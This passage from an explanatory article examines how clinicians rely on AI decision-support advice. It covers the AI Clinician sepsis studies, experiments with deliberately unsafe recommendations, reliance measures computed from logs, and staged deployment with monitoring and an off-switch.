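|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the system right | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the expert right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Neither right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
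| Total | 100 | 86 | 78 |

The expert and the co-pilot agreed in 70 cases before the advice and in 86 after it. The expert corrected a mistake in 12 of the 16 new agreements and made one in the other four. The expert's accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, but the co-pilot alone would have been right in 80% of cases, so there was no complementarity.

The expert followed four of the ten wrong recommendations that contradicted a right choice, an over-reliance rate of 40%. The expert also rejected eight of the 20 that would have corrected a mistake, so under-reliance was 40% too. If o and u are these two rates, E is the share of cases in which only the expert was right, and S is the share in which only the system was right, then

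accuracy together − expert's accuracy = S × (1 − u) − E × o

accuracy together − system's accuracy = E × (1 − o) − S × u

Here the first difference is +8 points and the second is −2. To outperform the system, this expert would have to reject less than 30% of the correct advice while rejecting wrong advice as often as before.

A co-pilot can still be useful without complementarity. If a physician has to make the decision anyway, patients are better off with 78% than with 70%. Complementarity is also not enough on its own. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a poor expert and a poor system can achieve it and still do badly together, that a good average can hide worse results for some groups, and that the gain may not justify the extra time.

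Even 100 cases give only rough estimates of the rates. The 95% interval for over-reliance is wide, from about 12% to 74%, because only ten cases tested it. A good system makes few mistakes, so researchers who want a precise rate often have to add wrong advice deliberately. They can't do that with real patients, which is one reason to use simulations.

### Intensive care doctors and the AI Clinician

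Several experiments have tested how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice on sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor judged 12 patients from a pool of 24.

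The doctors always saw the patient's record. Depending on the case, they might also see the doses other doctors had given similar patients or the AI's recommended doses with or without an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that made the patient most typical of the group the AI had assigned the patient to. Different doctors saw different information about the same patient, so the researchers could compare the doctors' doses.

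| Shown with the record | Difference in fluid (ml/h) | Difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

These are average differences from the doses of doctors who saw only the record. The AI's advice clearly influenced the doctors, but probably by less than the table suggests. The measure ignores direction, so it would show some difference even between two groups of doctors who saw the same screen. That may be why a difference of 70 ml/h was so far from statistical significance.

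The explanations had no additional influence. Doctors who rated them useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did, so asking experts whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out whether it changed their decisions. Some doctors complained that the measurements in the explanations made no physiological sense.

Nagendran and colleagues didn't record the dose each expert chose before seeing the advice, and nobody knows the right dose for these patients. The experiment therefore shows that advice changes the doses experts choose, but not how often they rely on it too much or too little.

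#### Accepting part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians more closely in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data from the same source and had each clinician think aloud while treating four patients. The clinicians had no advice for the first patient. For the other three, they saw the recommendation alone, then with an explanation, then with a ranking of alternative treatments. For each drug, they chose whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

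The clinicians' choices matched the AI's on both drugs about 42% of the time with advice and 33% of the time without it, so most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The nine-point difference is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −13 to +31 points if the decisions were independent.

These figures come from cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done, so they aren't estimates of how often clinicians would agree with it in daily work. The displays also always appeared in the same order, so practice could have affected the comparison between them.

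The transcripts show how clinicians used the advice, which the agreement rate leaves out. Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either followed it completely or made their own decision. The largest group, 12 clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or give the fluid first and wait to see whether the patient improved. Clinicians fully changed course to follow the AI in only 12 of the 72 decisions with advice.

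It is sensible for doctors to negotiate with the co-pilot, but this makes the co-pilot hard to evaluate. The AI Clinician chooses the two doses as a pair. If a doctor follows only one, the patient receives a treatment that neither the AI nor the doctor would have chosen alone, and an estimate of the AI's value is of little use in judging that treatment. Researchers should therefore record each part of a recommendation separately, along with any delay.

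Advice may also push clinicians away from usual practice without leading them to follow the AI's recommendation. Their choices matched the majority choice of senior doctors 63% of the time without advice and 50% with it. Of the 36 advised decisions that differed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. The drop in agreement with senior doctors wasn't statistically significant, but a study that measured only agreement with the AI would have missed it.

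Explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident, but did not noticeably change how often they followed its advice. The explanations also tended to make the cases seem harder. One doctor had assumed the AI was relying on the pressure in the central veins, but the explanation listed a kidney measurement instead, and the doctor spent extra effort working out why. Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further, for example by raising the legs to see how the circulation responded, which was information the AI did not have.

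### Deliberately unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, came closer to the basic design. They put 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed doses for six patients, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and prescribed again. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, two of which were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low.

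After each case, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also includes cases where doctors would not have stopped the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion.

Doctors would have let through the remaining 17% of dangerous recommendations, about 13 of 76, on their own judgement. The 29% is an imperfect measure of under-reliance, because a safe dose isn't necessarily the best one.

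The doctors' prescriptions give a less reassuring result than their answers about stopping. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

A doctor who starts at 100 ml/h, sees advice of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.25. The scores for safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. Unsafe advice moved vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 for safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors usually give. An expert can apparently recognise a recommendation as dangerous and still adjust a dose towards it.

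Fortunately, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before the advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked much more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). A hospital that gives a co-pilot to junior doctors at night, when no senior doctor is available, would lose much of this protection.

Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in.

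Half of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses that produced usable data. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or return to the patient's chart. Explanations are unlikely to protect patients if doctors don't consult them when the advice is unsafe.

Real use could go better or worse than this. The unsafe doses were extreme, a third of the advice was unsafe, and the doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the tool on live patients. These conditions probably made them more alert than they would be after months of good advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

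### The bedside evaluation

The AI Clinician's developers also planned to test it at the bedside, in trial NCT05748301. According to the registry entry on Syfrah (2023), they had first run it in "shadow mode", giving batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians who were not treating those patients. In the trial, they would run it in real time in four intensive care units at two London hospital trusts, with a target of 64 participants.

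The doctors were to say whether each suggested dose was appropriate, too high or too low, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. The study was due to end in June 2023, but the registry lists its status as unknown, and the researchers do not appear to have published any results. In a separate study, *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive care clinicians and nurses in London about the tool.

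Even complete results would not show whether the AI Clinician helps patients, because the study had no comparison group. Its purpose was to test whether the system could run reliably in a working hospital. Eight years after the original paper, the best evidence about how doctors use the AI Clinician's advice still comes from simulated decisions.

### When the pair does better than either alone

Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that people with AI can outperform people alone, but that researchers still struggle to achieve complementarity, which the meta-analysis calls "human-AI synergy". The 100-case example fits this pattern.

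More recently, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) showed that, under favourable conditions, teams of experts can do better with AI agents than either the people or the agents do alone. The evidence came from quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, the human team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two agents, and then gave a final answer.

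The researchers designed the questions so that people's and AI's strengths would offset each other's weaknesses, which made complementarity much easier to achieve. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second discussion. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind today's best.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from right advice (under-reliance) and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7%. But under-reliance reached 64.5% when one of the two agents supported the team's wrong first answer. Adding a second AI adviser can therefore make experts less likely to correct a mistake, especially if the advisers tend to make the same mistakes as the experts. When people and AI disagreed, choosing the answer by the AI's stated confidence was hardly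 better than chance.

Advice can also help when neither side starts with the right answer. In 5.5% of such cases, the teams reached the right answer after seeing the agents' suggestions. This can't happen in the 100-case example, where two deciders who are both wrong must have chosen the same option.

#### Randomised trials in medical practice

Trials with real patients usually compare experts who have a co-pilot with experts who don't. This measures the overall effect of the advice but not the reliance rates. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial of an AI tool that gave 66 physicians feedback on their treatment of 301 patients with sepsis. The tool checked whether the physicians had completed a standard set of tests and treatments within three and six hours of diagnosis. Compliance was 82.9% with the tool and 70.1% without it (p = 0.02).

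The report describes these as percentages of physicians. They are more likely to be percentages of patients, because a difference of this size between two groups of about 33 physicians would not be statistically significant.

The tool reminded physicians of the same steps that the trial counted, so higher compliance is good evidence that the reminders worked but weaker evidence that patients did better. Human reviewers reached the same conclusion as the tool in 92% of cases. To learn about over-reliance, we would need to know how physicians responded in the other 8%.

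The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which had a similar gap between process and outcome, suggests a practical way to study reliance without deliberately giving anyone bad advice. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them as safe and appropriate. Comparing how often clinicians followed those alerts with how often they followed the other 82 would show whether they could tell good advice from bad.

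### Measuring reliance from logs

Running such studies takes a lot of experts' time, so it is tempting to calculate everything from the records that a co-pilot keeps anyway. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, propose four measures of this kind for an AI agent that helps an analyst design charts:

- complementarity, as defined above;
- the number of corrections the analyst makes before the chart is good enough, and how much each one improves it;
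- how often the analyst accepts good and bad proposals;
- whether the agent needs fewer corrections in later sessions because it has kept what the analyst taught it.

A fifth measure, which covers trust, workload and the analyst's sense of control, requires a questionnaire.

The measure of reliance can mislead if the log doesn't record the expert's first choice. In the 100-case example, the system is wrong 20 times, and the expert's final choice matches the wrong advice in 14 of them. The log would show over-reliance of 70%, although in ten of those 14 cases the expert had already made the same mistake. The expert would also appear to reject right advice in only 10% of cases, or eight of 80, because the log includes 60 cases in which the expert needed no correction. Together, these rates would make the expert appear to trust the system far too much. When only the cases in which the expert's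 first choice differed from the advice are counted, both rates are 40% (four of ten and eight of 20).

Li and Nakahara tested their measures on data from a semiconductor factory, with 1,567 production runs and hundreds of sensor readings. The task was to choose the few readings that best distinguished failed runs. A program simulated the analyst, and the researchers set how much the simulated analyst knew, how readily it accepted proposals and how much it explored. As they made it accept proposals more readily, measured over-reliance rose from 0 to 100% and under-reliance fell from 100% to 0. This is a good check of the measures because the researchers knew what the answer should be.

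The simulated pair did better than either member alone in 34.7% of the settings, all of them with an analyst who knew no more than a quarter of the relevant readings. More knowledgeable analysts did better alone, partly because the program gave them direct knowledge of what the score rewarded. When the researchers gave more weight to how readable the charts were, the pair did better than either member alone in 67% of the settings. The simulation can't show that the agent would help a person, because real analysts get tired, become attached to their first idea and learn from experience, and nobody fitted the program to data about such people.

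Running the simulation more times would make its averages more precise without making the simulated analyst more realistic. Li and Nakahara therefore report no p-values, make no claim about benefits to people, and propose a human study as the next step.

Experts may correct a co-pilot less often even if it hasn't improved. In the researchers' test of memory, the average number of corrections fell from 2.18 to 0.70 over five sessions when the agent remembered earlier feedback. The later data could have been easier, but the researchers ruled this out by repeating the sessions without memory, and the number of corrections rose from 1.95 to 2.47. In a hospital, corrections could also fall because doctors have stopped checking.

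### From silent running to monitoring

Zhao recommends starting with tests on past data, followed by silent running, limited use, a controlled trial and continuous monitoring. Zhao says that a material change after launch should trigger a review, a return to the previous arrangement or a new evaluation, but does not say how large the change must be. An institution should set its own limits before each stage, because people who have invested in a system will find reasons to continue. The table lists some suggested limits and adds a simulation before live use.

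| Stage | Who sees the advice | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody who is treating the patient | The system recommends a known hazard, its advice often arrives too late, or a blind panel clearly prefers the experts' choices |
| Simulation with some wrong advice | Experts treating simulated patients | Experts do worse with the advice than without it, or over-reliance exceeds the agreed limit |
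| Limited live use | A small trained group that records first choices | The advice contributes to a serious injury, or experts can't review it in the time they have |
| Controlled trial | Randomly chosen experts or wards | An independent committee finds that harm has crossed a limit set in advance |
| Routine use | All intended users | Errors, overrides or outcomes move outside their expected range |

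Silent running, which means recording a system's alerts without showing them to doctors, can reveal a weak system before it affects anyone. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, when independent researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A hospital could have discovered this through a few months of silent running.

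The silent period has to be long enough to detect dangerous errors. If experts review 300 randomly chosen recommendations and find none that is dangerous, the true rate is probably below 1%. A co-pilot that makes 1,000 recommendations a week could still make up to ten dangerous ones in that time, so the next stages must show that doctors would catch them.

In the controlled trial, randomising doctors or wards is usually better than randomising individual patients. A doctor who learns something from the advice on one patient will apply it to the next, including patients treated without the co-pilot, which would make the co-pilot look less useful than it is. The committee should not end the trial early just because agreement or compliance has improved. Serious harms may be too rare for any trial of reasonable size to detect, so monitoring has to look for them.

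Once a co-pilot is in routine use, hospitals often compare patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors didn't. The same review reports this comparison for TREWS, a sepsis warning system studied in more than 590,000 patient encounters. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Acting on the alerts may explain some of this difference, but the comparison could be confounded, for example if doctors respond more slowly on crowded wards. Introducing the system on different wards at randomly chosen dates would give a fairer comparison.

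For overrides, the hospital can calculate an expected range. Suppose doctors normally reject 30% of the advice and receive 200 recommendations a week. Chance alone will rarely move the weekly figure outside

30% ± 3 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 20% to 40%

A rise in disagreement to 45% may mean that the system has become worse or that its data feed has broken. A fall to 15% deserves just as much attention, although it will look like success on a chart of agreement. It may mean that the advice has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. If doctors already decide a random share of cases before seeing the advice, to keep up their skills, a panel can judge the disagreements in those cases to find out which explanation is right.

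Somebody on duty must have the authority to switch the co-pilot off without waiting for a committee, and the staff need to know how to work without it. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the earlier results no longer apply, so the new version should go back to silent running.
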